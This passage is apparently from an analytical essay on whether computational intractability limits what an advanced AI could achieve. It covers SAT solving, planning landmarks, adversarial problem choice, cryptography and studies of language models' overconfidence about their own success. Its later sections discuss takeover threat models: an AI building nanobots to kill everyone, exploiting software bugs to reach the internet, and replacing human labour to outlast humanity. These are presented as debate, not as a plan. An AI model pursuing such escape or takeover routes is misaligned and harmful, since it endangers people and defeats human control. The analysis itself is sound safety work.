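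Even rough predictions are useful for choosing between methods. *SATzilla* (2011) describes a program that predicts how long several solvers would take on a formula and runs the one it expects to be fastest. An early version won five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions, although its predictions were often off by a factor of up to ten. Hutter and colleagues mention an earlier system for planning problems that tried algorithms in order of their chance of success divided by their expected running time, which is Weitzman's order when all the prizes are equal.

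### Restarts and backdoors

An agent doesn't have to predict which attempts will fail if it can abandon them without losing much time. Many solvers make some choices at random, and their running time on a single instance can vary enormously from run to run. Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and their colleagues found in the late 1990s that these times often have a *heavy tail*. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) defines this to mean that the chance of a run lasting longer than a given time falls more slowly than any exponential. Very long runs are therefore much more common than you would expect from the typical run.

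Suppose a search finishes within a minute one time in ten and otherwise takes 1,000 hours. Running it to the end takes about 900 hours on average. Stopping after a minute and restarting with new random choices, as many times as needed, cuts the average to about ten minutes. Gomes and her colleagues showed that such restarts largely remove the heavy tail of run times, and most leading SAT solvers now use them.

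Restarts can also greatly reduce the work needed to solve a hard problem without making it tractable. In *Restart method and exponential acceleration of random 3-SAT instances resolutions*, Cocco and Monasson analysed an older solving method on random formulas just below the critical ratio. Nearly every run took exponentially long, but a tiny fraction took time proportional to the size of the formula. At 3.5 clauses per variable, according to *Exponentially hard problems are sometimes polynomial*, one full run on N variables takes about 2^(0.035N) steps, while restarting takes about N × 2^(0.011N). For 1,000 variables, restarts reduce the work from 34 billion steps to two million. For 5,000 variables, a computer performing a billion steps a second would still need nearly 6,000 years, even with restarts.

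Restarts made every method tested in *Counting-Based Search* (2014) worse on one task, the Market Split Problem. Heavy tails also don't explain why restarts help modern solvers, which learn from the contradictions they encounter. *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020) points out that restarts help even some of these solvers that make no random choices.

A formula may also have a *backdoor*, a small set of variables whose values, once fixed, make the rest of the formula easy to solve. If ten of a formula's 1,000 variables form a backdoor, there are only 1,024 ways to set them, and each leaves a formula that is easy to solve. A route can have something similar, such as one design decision that makes all the work after it routine.

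But a solver must find a backdoor before using it, so Gaspers and Szeider (2011), in *Backdoors to Satisfaction*, treat finding and using one as separate steps, each with its own difficulty. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten variables out of 1,000, which is far too many to try, although better methods exist for some kinds of backdoor. *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) shows that, if P and NP differ, some families of formulas are hard to solve even though their backdoors are easy to find. These backdoors are too large for a solver to try all their settings. If hard instances are common anywhere in NP, they are almost as common in families like these.

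### Why no test works for every instance

Running a method for a minute shows whether it solves an instance within a minute, but a useful test would have to be much faster than that. No such test can work for every program. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applied the test to itself, then ran past the deadline if the test predicted it would finish in time, and stopped at once if the test predicted it wouldn't. The test would be wrong about that program either way.

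That program is contrived, but the same difficulty comes up in ordinary research. A mathematician planning a proof would like to know which of the lemmas she needs have proofs of under 50 pages. In standard formal systems, deciding whether a statement has a proof within a given length is NP-complete, so an efficient test that was right about every statement and every length would mean that P equals NP. If she sets no limit on length, no test, however slow, can be right about every statement.

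*Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) goes further, stating a "strong belief" that no set of parameters satisfactorily describes the hard instances of a hard problem. This is an informed opinion, and the XOR formulas are consistent with it. But these limits apply to tests that must never be wrong. Models that predict running times are sometimes wrong but still accurate enough for choosing solvers.

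### Do language models know what they will fail at?

An agent would often have to rely on its own judgment of its chances, because most real subproblems aren't formulas with 138 measurable features. Researchers have recently tested such judgments by asking language models to predict their success before they start a task.

Researchers usually test a model's forecasts of its own success for overconfidence and discrimination. A model is *overconfident* if its average forecast is higher than its success rate. Its *discrimination* is its ability to give higher forecasts to tasks it will solve than to tasks it will fail. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Random forecasts would score about 0.5 and perfect ones 1.

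*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models from three companies could predict their own success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

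They also tested whether the models would turn down work they couldn't do. Each model was offered nine contracts in sequence that paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failure, with tasks chosen so that the model could solve about half. A model that accepted everything would break even, and one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, though it hadn't become better at telling the tasks apart. Declining contracts at random would have earned nothing on average, so it must already have had some idea which tasks it was more likely to fail and started to act on it.

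All the models chose sensibly given their own forecasts, but those forecasts were too high. Errors this large can reverse the result of Weitzman's rule. Suppose a route has a prize of 100 and a cost of 30. An agent that thinks its chance of success is 77% gets an index of 61, so the route looks attractive, but if the true chance is 22%, the index is −36 and the agent should not try it.

Those two percentages come from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which used longer tasks that require changes to several code files. A second copy of each model estimated the first copy's chance of success on 100 tasks, either by inspecting the code beforehand or by reviewing the finished work.

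| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The forecasts made beforehand were slightly better than the later ones at distinguishing tasks the models would solve from tasks they would fail, although with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Forecasts made during the work were also little help, because the GPT and Claude models usually became less confident as they went on, about equally on tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail. An agent that abandoned routes whenever its confidence fell would drop good routes about as readily as bad ones.

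Overconfidence is the easier fault to repair. Kaddour and colleagues removed almost all the error in GPT's average forecasts with a simple statistical correction based on its record. But lowering every forecast in the same way doesn't change their order, so it doesn't help the agent choose between tasks. Asking other models may not help much either, because the models' errors are correlated. Before the work began, the three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

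More capable models may have the same problem. Suvarna and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points, compared with 22 to 41 for the two smaller models. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B each predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. More recently, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 long engineering tasks with hidden tests. The models overestimated their scores on the hidden tests by an average of 21 points. They made these forecasts after working on a task for hours, so the figure doesn't show how well they would have chosen tasks in advance.

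*Discrimination* above chance doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a model may only be noticing that some tasks are hard for everyone. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes ways to tell the two apart. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that frontier models' predictions of their own behaviour matched the behaviour of smaller models about as well as their own. Even without self-knowledge, an agent choosing a route will avoid many failures if it avoids what is hard for everyone. But it will miss the routes that would give it an advantage over people, which are those that are easy for it and hard for everyone else.

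A model's internal activity may contain more information about its chances of success than its stated estimates do. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on this activity, recorded before the model began its answer, to predict whether it would succeed. On mathematics problems, the classifiers' AUROC was 0.78 when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned briefly and 0.64 when it reasoned at length, although it solved more problems with longer reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used such predictions to send each problem to a suitable model, which matched the accuracy of the best single model on one set of problems at up to 70% lower cost. Like the models of solver running times, the classifiers needed a record of earlier successes and failures on similar problems.

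### Settling for some of the easy routes

An agent with many routes to its goal can look for ones that are recognisably easy and ignore the rest, even if many of those would also have worked. It therefore doesn't need to judge every route correctly. Protein designers did this when they chose sequences with wide energy margins. Similarly, a SAT formula is always easy to solve if no clause involves more than two variables, and it is easy to check whether a formula meets this condition.

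Suppose a test recognises only one in ten tractable routes but never approves an intractable one. The agent in this section's first example would then need 50,000 routes instead of 5,000 to have a 99% chance of finding one. This tenfold increase matters a lot to an agent with a few dozen routes, but little to a protein designer choosing among 10^600 sequences.

The premise that an agent can find a tractable route using few resources therefore holds fairly well when it has many short routes, when their difficulties don't share a cause, and when it has either a record of similar problems or ways to try and fail that use few resources. A company that wants to spend less on deliveries meets these conditions, but an agent with a single resource-intensive attempt at something nobody has done before doesn't. Present-day language models would be poor guides for such an agent, since their forecasts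 before starting a long task distinguish success from failure only a little better than guessing. Future systems may forecast much better, but that can't help an agent find a tractable route if it has none.

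## Goals that put a hard subproblem on every route

A goal has no tractable route if every route to it includes the same intractable subproblem, and whether this happens often depends on how the goal is worded. An agent that wants to prove something new about prime numbers can choose a statement that is easy to prove, but if it wants to prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, every route requires establishing that one statement.

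### Landmarks

An *unavoidable subproblem* is one that lies on every route to a goal. Automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, has a precise version of this idea. A planning task consists of a starting state, a set of possible actions and some facts that must hold at the end, and a plan is any sequence of actions that brings those facts about. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a *landmark* as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan.

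In their example, toy blocks A, B and C stand on a table, and D sits on C. The goal is to have C on A and B on D. Nobody can pick up C while D is on it, so "nothing is on C" is a landmark, although the goal doesn't mention it. A planner that overlooks this may put B on D straight away, which achieves half the goal, and then have to take B off again to get at C.

A landmark can be easy to achieve. Clearing C, for example, takes one move. Hoffmann and colleagues look for landmarks because they make planning easier. Their program gives a planner one landmark at a time to aim for, which often made planners much faster, though their plans were usually slightly longer. So anyone who thinks an unavoidable subproblem will stop an AI has to show that it is intractable as well as unavoidable.

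Showing that a subproblem is unavoidable can itself be intractable. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, as hard as deciding whether a planning task has any solution. (PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes all of NP.) This is because a fact is a landmark exactly when forbidding it leaves the task with no plan.

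Their program therefore finds only some of the landmarks. It works backwards from the goal. For each fact it needs, it looks at the actions that could achieve that fact earliest, and any precondition they all share becomes a candidate. It then tests each candidate by removing every action that could produce it and checking whether the goal is still reachable in a simplified world where no action undoes an earlier one, which is easy to determine. If the goal is unreachable even in this easier world, the candidate is certainly a landmark. Otherwise the program drops the candidate, which sometimes means losing a real landmark.

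The test is necessary because the backward search can propose false landmarks. In one example, a traveller can get from city A to city D either through E or by a longer road through B and C. The search uses only the earliest way of reaching D, which is from E, so it proposes E as a landmark. The test rejects E because she could take the longer road instead.

People who argue that a hard problem stands in an AI's way often stop at the backward search. They find an intractable step in the most obvious plan and conclude that the goal is out of reach. To finish the argument, they would have to show that the agent still fails when it has no means of achieving that step but has everything else it might want.

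A goal can also be unreachable even when no single landmark is the cause. If a flood closes E and a landslide closes C, the traveller can't reach D, though neither city lies on both roads. Someone can therefore show that a goal is unreachable by finding a different obstacle on each route, but they must be sure they have found every route.

### One shared subproblem

The earlier route-counting model allowed for obstacles that routes have in common, and a landmark is the extreme case. Let q be the chance that the agent can solve the shared subproblem, r the chance that everything else on a given route is tractable, and n the number of routes. If the other parts of the routes are independent, the chance of success is

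q × [1 − (1 − r)^n].

The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so the whole can't exceed q. If q is 0.05, the agent's chance of success is at most 5%, even with a million routes. The table uses r = 0.1 and compares this case with one where every route has a separate subproblem of the same difficulty.

| Routes | Same 5% subproblem on every route | A separate 5% subproblem on each route |
|---|---|---|
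| 10 | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 99% |

When every route shares a subproblem, looking for more routes soon becomes a waste of time, and the agent should work on the subproblem instead. If it can raise q, its chance of solving the subproblem, from 5% to 50%, ten routes are enough for a 33% chance of success.

But a landmark is a fact, and there may be many ways to bring it about. An estimate of q has to cover all of them, including those nobody has thought of yet. If the usual method has a 5% chance of working, q could still be higher than 5%.

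### A named target

The simplest goal that removes an agent's choice of problem is one that names the problem, such as proving a particular theorem. The agent can still choose its method of proof. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's results on First Proof and on Thomas Bloom's conjectures shows how much results depend on who chooses the problem.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that reaching a specific goal would also solve another problem. Once they knew that the modularity conjecture about elliptic curves implied Fermat's Last Theorem, more than three centuries of failed attempts to prove the theorem became a reason to think the conjecture was hard too. Complexity theorists use the same kind of argument to show that a problem is NP-hard. They prove that an efficient method for solving it would also efficiently solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

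It is easy to read too much into such arguments, because an unavoidable subproblem can still turn out to be tractable. Many specialists took the modularity conjecture's link to Fermat's Last Theorem as a sign that the conjecture was out of reach, but within a decade Wiles proved enough of it to establish the theorem.

### An exact optimum

An agent that insists on the best possible result has to find that result and confirm that nothing beats it. In *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, Helmert (2006) compared how hard it is to find any plan with how hard it is to find the shortest one, for ten standard test problems from two international planning competitions. In the table, "easy" means that a polynomial-time method exists.

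| Planning problem | Some plan | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Five problems about deliveries, flights, rovers and satellites | Easy | NP-hard |
| Restoring power after a fault | Easy | Easy |
| The card game FreeCell | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Pumping oil products through pipelines | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Moving aircraft around an airport | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Driving communicating programs into deadlock | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

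For the problems in the first row, a planner can deal with one subgoal at a time, for example by delivering one parcel and then going back for the next. This always works and takes polynomial time. The shortest plan combines trips, and finding the best combination is NP-hard. Half of the ten problems therefore support the idea that an agent creates a hard subproblem for itself by demanding an optimal plan.

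The power problem is an exception. After a fault, an engineer has to open the switches next to the faulty lines and then reconnect everything else by closing as few switches as possible. Helmert shows that a simple greedy method always finds the shortest plan, but his proof relies on every switch joining at most two lines. If a switch may join more, finding the shortest plan becomes NP-hard.

In the last four rows of the table, lowering the standard doesn't help in the worst case. Aircraft at a crowded airport can block one another like the pieces of a sliding puzzle, and in some instances even the shortest plan has exponentially many steps, too many to write down in a reasonable time. Real airports presumably avoid such positions by leaving aircraft room to move. The complexity also depends on how the problem is encoded, and an earlier formulation of the same traffic problem has a different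 complexity.

These ten problems aren't a random sample of planning tasks. Helmert notes that the organisers of the later competition looked for realistic and structurally interesting problems and wanted at least one to be PSPACE-complete. Worst-case hardness also doesn't mean that planners fail on typical instances. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2005) describes vast progress on competition problems between 1998 and 2004, most of it due to estimates based on the same simplified world, in which no action undoes another.

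### A guarantee

A *guarantee goal* is one that an agent meets only if a certain kind of event never happens. Showing that a program has no flaws is a guarantee goal, but finding one flaw is not.

The goal of the deadlock problem in Helmert's list is to find a flaw, a state in which several programs are each waiting for another and none can continue. In a well-known example, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up one fork, nobody can ever eat. Helmert proves that the shortest route to deadlock in the competition's version takes two steps per philosopher, and anyone can write it down immediately.

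Suppose somebody changes the rules to prevent this and wants to show that deadlock is impossible. One bad sequence would have been enough to expose the flaw, but the guarantee has to cover every possible sequence. If there are 20 programs and each can be in any of six states, there are up to 3.7 quadrillion combinations to rule out. Clever proofs can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, but a given proof method may not allow a short proof, as with the formula about pigeons and holes.

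Proving that a program has no flaws requires dealing with every part of it, so a single intractable part is enough to prevent the proof. An attacker who gets stuck on one part can try another, and can stop after finding one flaw. But for a method that must always answer correctly, the two tasks are equally hard in the worst case, because determining whether a flaw exists also determines whether the program is free of flaws.

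The defender may still have a choice if the goal is to have a program that does the job and has no flaw, rather than to show that a particular program has no flaw. The programmers can then write one that is easy to verify. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, did this. They kept the kernel below 10,000 lines of code, designed it with verification in mind, and in 2009 completed a proof that the code meets its specification.

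A security proof covers only what its model describes. Timing attacks, which infer a secret key from how long a computer takes to use it, have broken implementations of provably secure ciphers because the proofs did not model timing. The same limit applies to any goal of guaranteeing something about the physical world, including an agent's goal of never losing control.

### As much as possible

An agent that wants as much of something as possible will start with the easy options and eventually run out of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 problems, an agent that wants ten solutions never needs to attempt a hard problem, but one that wants all the solutions it can get will run out of easy problems after about 95 solutions, and its success rate will then drop sharply.

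The best-known evidence for such a decline is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues compare rates of technical progress with the number of researchers producing it. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They find similar declines in research productivity for crops and medicine.

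The figures fit the obvious explanation, that researchers had the easy ideas first, but productivity would also fall if more researchers duplicated one another's work. The decline also depends on measuring progress in percentages, as Bloom and his colleagues do. A doubling adds a few thousand transistors to an early chip but billions to a modern one, so productivity would have risen sharply if they had counted transistors added per researcher.

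Declining productivity also differs from intractability. The chip industry kept finding routes to the next doubling, though each one cost more. An agent that maximises without limit never reaches a subproblem at which its goal fails. It gets less and less for its effort but keeps what it has already gained. In the example, the agent has about 95 of the 115 solutions it can ever expect before it starts on the hard problems. Unlimited maximisation therefore supports the intractability argument least of the four kinds of goal. It supports a ceiling on growth like Naam's, but an agent could gain a great deal of power below that ceiling.

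### Conditions that remove routes

A goal's side conditions can rule out many of the routes that it would otherwise leave open. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal gives the example of calculating a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons can't have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. In principle, anyone can calculate it from one known equation. But for a salt crystal with 28 electrons, describing the electrons' state on even a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, takes 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

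Physicists use approximations instead. A fast one, whose running time grows as the cube of the number of electrons, is often wrong by a factor of two or more. A more accurate one, whose running time grows as the fourth power, often comes close but is off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Both running times are polynomial, yet in titotal's illustration, going from 100 electrons to 10,000 increases the fast method's time from one minute to two years and the more accurate method's from 100 minutes to 19,000 years. titotal concludes that no current method can guarantee an answer within 1% for an arbitrary new material.

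Physicists who want a useful material rarely face that task, which combines a named target with a guarantee. They start with hundreds or thousands of candidates, discard most of them with a rough calculation, and apply better calculations to the rest. Then they make the few that remain in a laboratory and measure them. The measurement replaces the calculation that nobody can do. If a rule forbade experiments, the physicists would have to do that calculation, and the problem would become intractable.

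titotal applied the same reasoning to a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI orders proteins over the internet and persuades somebody to mix them. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds better factories, and these build a weapon that kills everyone at once. titotal divided the scenario into five steps and asked whether an AI could carry out each one within a few tries and with almost no experiments. The answer was a probability above 99% that at least one step would fail this test, though titotal called the judgments about the separate steps guesses.

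The ban on experiments makes sense in this case because the scenario depends on surprise, and every experiment takes time and might attract attention. titotal accepted that an AI that experimented might still succeed, but thought it would be slower, make mistakes, and give people something to watch for.

A second post, dankrad's *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, argues that the AI would lack data. An experienced engineer can design a complex circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every component thoroughly. Nobody has tested the components of a new kind of nanomachine, and dankrad doubts that measurements made for other purposes contain the missing facts. dankrad thinks even 10,000 parallel attempts wouldn't be enough unless the AI could learn from the results and try again.

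Yudkowsky replied with his argument about AlphaFold and specially chosen proteins. He also denied that a superintelligence would need to choose between simulating a system and thinking about it, since it would efficiently compute whatever it needed to know. Others suggested how this might work, starting with the great deal of information that published data already contain about how molecules interact. An AI would need compute-intensive simulations only for its basic building blocks, since it could use simpler models to combine them. And a good design tolerates errors, as old bridges did when their builders couldn't calculate the stresses.

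dankrad agreed that engineers design for tolerance, but said that finding tolerant designs usually takes experiments, as it did for a reliable transistor. This seems the stronger position on molecular machines, given how many designed proteins still fail in the laboratory, though the failures show what present tools can do and not what a superintelligence could. One person who defended success at the first attempt leaned towards thinking it possible, but wouldn't have bet on it at even odds.

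titotal's post also argued that an AI couldn't guess a person's password on the first try from a week of chat transcripts. If the password was the name of titotal's first cat, the AI would need to work out how a stranger who once met titotal's parents had named it. Max H., a commenter on the post, objected to the whole method. He replied that much of the difficulty came from the condition "using my chatlog alone". Computer systems are full of bugs, so an AI seeking internet access could look for one instead of guessing the password. In general, he argued, a proof that something is intractable under a restricted model shows only that the AI must step outside the model.

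titotal answered that some things are impossible, and that anyone who believes a workable plan exists has to produce it. It isn't enough to say that the AI would think of something. titotal also thought that if Yudkowsky's chosen scenario failed after his two decades of thought, all such plans might fail. Max H. replied that this was a much weaker claim than impossibility.

Each side is right about what the other has to show. A sceptic has to find an obstacle on every route, and titotal examined only one. A believer has to describe one complete route with no intractable step, and saying "it will step outside your model" doesn't do that. titotal later wrote a longer study of the scenario's diamond-like machines, *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (2023). When a critic complained that it didn't settle the larger question, titotal replied that the study investigated only one method and had never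 been a debunking of AI risk as a whole.

dankrad comes closer to naming a landmark. The post concedes that there are much easier ways to kill everyone than nanobots, but observes that most of them would leave the AI with no one to make its chips or supply its electricity. If an AI wants to outlast humanity, "something other than people maintains the hardware" must become true on every route. Nanobots are only one way to achieve that, and dankrad names others that could become available over several decades, such as humanoid robots and factories that can make new machines without retooling. The hard problem of designing nanobots is therefore avoidable, though the need to replace human labour is not. How long this would take an advanced AI is largely unexplored. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* complains that almost nobody estimates how long such a system would need to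 develop a particular technology.

### Settling for good enough

The natural objection to this classification is that real agents seldom demand perfection. The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for people's habit of choosing the first option they find that meets some standard. A capable agent could do the same, and then it wouldn't need exact optima, absolute guarantees or unlimited quantities.

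This is often correct for exact optima. The near-optimal world tour mentioned earlier would satisfy any traveller, and in half of Helmert's problems, an agent that accepts a longer plan avoids the hard subproblem completely. But even a "good enough" standard may be too strict. In *Approximation Properties of Planning Benchmarks*, Helmert, Mattmüller and Röger classify competition problems by how closely efficient methods can approach the shortest plan. For some problems, these methods can find plans within a fixed multiple of its length. *How Good is Almost Perfect?* adds that, for every problem from the first four competitions whose optimum is NP-hard, an efficient way to estimate the number of remaining steps to within a fixed error would imply that P equals NP. An agent might therefore find a plan at most twice as long as the shortest one, but have no efficient way to always estimate the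 shortest plan's length to within five steps.

Settling also works for an agent that wants a lot of something, if a low enough amount would satisfy it. An agent that will settle for 90 of the 1,000 problems can expect to reach that number with easy ones alone, but one that needs 110 will have to solve some hard ones.

An agent that settles for less than a guarantee gets a result that will probably not fail, instead of one that never will. Whether this is acceptable depends mostly on how long the result has to last. If control software has a 1% chance of a fatal fault each year, it has a 61% chance of running for 50 years without one, but less than a 1% chance of running for 500. This software may be good enough for the owner of a factory that will close in 20 years. An agent that needs the software to run indefinitely has to keep reducing the yearly risk, because any constant risk, however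 small, will eventually lead to a fatal fault.

An agent has the least room to compromise when its goal names a specific target. Proving a weaker theorem, or finding a protein that binds something else, doesn't achieve the goal. The agent can settle for a substitute only if the target was a means to a further end that it can reach another way. For example, an AI that wanted to get online could look for a software bug instead of working out the name of titotal's cat, but that wouldn't help someone who wanted to know the name itself.

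## Opponents who choose the problem

A *contested goal* is one that other agents are trying to stop the agent from reaching. Contested goals are a harder test for the route-choice reply because opponents can respond when the agent changes its route, while an obstacle like a flood doesn't. The agent still picks its routes, but its opponents help determine which problems it meets along them.

Suppose a method succeeds on 99% of instances. An agent using it will succeed 99% of the time if instances turn up by chance, but may never succeed if an opponent knows the other 1% and chooses each instance. The method's record on ordinary instances is the same in both cases.

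### A list built to defeat a sorting method

The sorting method Quicksort shows the effect on a small scale. It picks one item, called the pivot, splits the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and sorts each part the same way. If the pivots fall near the middle, each round halves the parts, and a million items need about 20 rounds. Each round handles every item once, so the total is about n log n, or 2 × 10^7 steps. If every pivot is the smallest item left, each round removes only one item, and the total rises to roughly n², or 10^12 steps. At a billion steps a second, the sort would take a fiftieth of a second in the first case and about 17 minutes in the second.

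Random lists are very rarely bad, but anyone who knows how the program picks its pivots can build a bad one. Gwern mentions that this leaves Quicksort open to denial-of-service attacks, in which somebody overloads a computer by sending it the lists that take longest to sort.

Quicksort can avoid this problem by picking its pivots at random. An opponent who can't predict the random choices can't prepare a bad list, and the expected time is about n log n for every list. Merge sort avoids the problem without randomness. So an opponent's choice of instance does little harm when an efficient method exists for all instances and the agent can switch to it. If P and NP differ, NP-hard problems have no such method.

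### From one good move to a reply for every answer

An opponent can also change what kind of problem the agent faces. For a problem in NP, a "yes" answer has a short proof that is easy to check. If the question is "Can you finish this puzzle in 20 moves?", the proof is a list of 20 moves that finishes it.

If an opponent has ten possible answers to each move, a list of 20 moves no longer proves that the agent can win, since the opponent may depart from it. A proof that the agent can force a win has to contain a reply to every sequence of answers, and there may be 10^20 of those. A computer could still settle the question with little memory by following one line of play to the end, noting who won, and reusing the same memory for the next line. It would need room for only 20 moves and 20 answers at a time, though it might need to go through all 10^20 lines. This is why questions about who can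 win a game of limited length belong to PSPACE, which limits a computer's memory but not its time.

SAT changes in the same way when an opponent sets some of the variables. The ordinary problem is to decide whether *there is* a setting of the variables that makes a formula true. In the game version, two players take turns setting the variables, and the first player tries to make the formula true. The question is then whether there is a value for the first variable such that, *for every* value of the second, there is a value for the third, and so on. When these quantifiers, "there is" and "for every", alternate without a fixed limit, the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE. Go, generalized to boards of any size, is at least as hard.

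The order of play can determine whether an agent succeeds. For example, suppose a formula is true when exactly one of x and y is true. An agent that sets both variables can satisfy it by making x true and y false. If an opponent sets y after seeing x, the opponent can copy x and make the formula false. If the opponent has to set y first, the agent can always win by giving x the opposite value. An agent that can hide its choice or choose last therefore removes some of the opponent's advantage.

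Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, though nearly everyone expects it to be. Also, not every game against an opponent is hard. In Nim, where players take turns removing objects from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes gives a winning move whenever one exists.

### Using a solver's mistakes to find more of them

PSPACE results, like NP-hardness, concern the worst case, and an opponent must find a worst-case instance to exploit it. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* raises the possibility that hard instances of SAT are so difficult to generate that nobody ever encounters one. If so, choosing the instance would give an opponent little advantage.

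Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, rule out a strong form of this possibility. Assuming only that P and NP differ, they show how to take any efficient method for deciding whether SAT formulas are satisfiable and efficiently produce at most three formulas, at least one of which the method gets wrong.

The searcher is a longer procedure that runs the method, here called the solver, and requires evidence for each "yes". If the solver answers yes to a formula, the searcher runs it on the two shorter formulas made by setting the first variable to true and to false. If the solver answers no to both, its three answers contradict one another, so at least one is wrong. Otherwise, the searcher repeats this step with a shorter formula that received a yes until every variable has a value, then checks whether those values make the original formula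 true. If they don't, the solver's last yes was wrong. The searcher answers yes only when it has found values that make the formula true, so its yes is never wrong.

But if P and NP differ, the searcher must miss some satisfiable formulas. Consider the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of length n that the searcher misses". This is true for infinitely many values of n. When it is true, it also has a short proof, consisting of the missed formula and a setting that satisfies it. The statement therefore belongs to NP, and a standard translation turns it into a SAT formula, F. Now run the searcher on F, for an n where the statement is true. There are three possible outcomes:

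1. The solver's answers contradict one another. The formulas involved, at most three, include one that it gets wrong.
2. The solver answers no to F. Since F is satisfiable, this is a mistake.
3. The searcher finds a setting that satisfies F. The setting spells out a satisfiable formula that the searcher misses. Running the searcher on that formula can't produce a yes, so it must produce a mistake of one of the first two kinds.

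The solver has to answer a question about its own failures, and it either answers incorrectly or reveals an instance that leads to another failure.

Gutfreund and colleagues describe the result in terms of Impagliazzo's five worlds. In Heuristica, where NP problems are easy on average, each source of instances may still need a different method. They imagine another world, Super-Heuristica, where a single method does well on every source that anyone could efficiently generate. They prove that this world doesn't exist. If P and NP differ, every efficient method does well only on particular sources, and an opponent may be able to supply a different one.

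The theorem has limits that matter in a contest. The construction uses the solver's code, because F describes how the solver runs. Gutfreund and colleagues report that Albert Atserias later found a version for small circuits that only needs to run the circuit and observe its answers. The original construction also takes more computing power than the solver does. It is certain to work for infinitely many formula lengths, but these may be far apart. The opponent can't be sure which of the three formulas is the bad one, or always prove that any of them is.

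The formulas are also tailored to one solver, so an agent that changes its method may find them easy. Gutfreund and colleagues construct a single source of instances that causes trouble for every efficient method, but generating them takes somewhat more than polynomial time, and the guaranteed rate of mistakes shrinks as the formulas grow. The *Report on Generic Case Complexity* describes an older result by Nancy Lynch, which shows that every yes-or-no problem outside P contains an infinite set of instances such that any method is fast on only finitely many of them. But this result doesn't give an opponent a quick way to produce those instances.

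The theorem therefore gives an opponent a good deal of power in principle but much less in practice, because few opponents can choose the formula an agent faces and make the agent's success depend on the answer.

### Hardness made on purpose

Cryptographers choose the problem an agent must solve to reach its goal. The *Report on Generic Case Complexity* treats attacks on a cipher as methods that solve some instances of the underlying problem, and good keys as the instances on which those methods fail. The designer must make nearly every key a good one.

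Around 1980, Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi devised a cipher for which finding every key was NP-hard, but Abraham Lempel showed that an attacker could find most keys easily. The person who uses the cipher also needs to know the answer to the hard problem. For example, she can multiply two large primes to create a hard instance and its answer together. The theorem about SAT doesn't give her both, because its procedure may produce a formula that a solver fails on without producing the solution.

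A well-designed cipher greatly favours the defender. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. One more bit doubles that time but gives the user almost no extra work. Being more intelligent helps an attacker only if they find a much better method than trying keys.

Pebblebed proposes building barriers around AI out of problems like these, on the ground that intractability results hold however clever the attacker is. But the essay gives complexity theory more credit than it has earned here. Gutfreund and colleagues point out that public candidates for one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, rely on particular problems such as factoring, and that nobody has shown any of these to be as hard as an NP-complete problem. P and NP could differ and every such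 function still be easy to reverse. A large quantum computer would factor efficiently, which is why cryptographers are moving to other problems. (The one-time pad needs no assumption of this kind, but its key must be random, secret, used only once and as long as the message.)

### Through the cipher or round it

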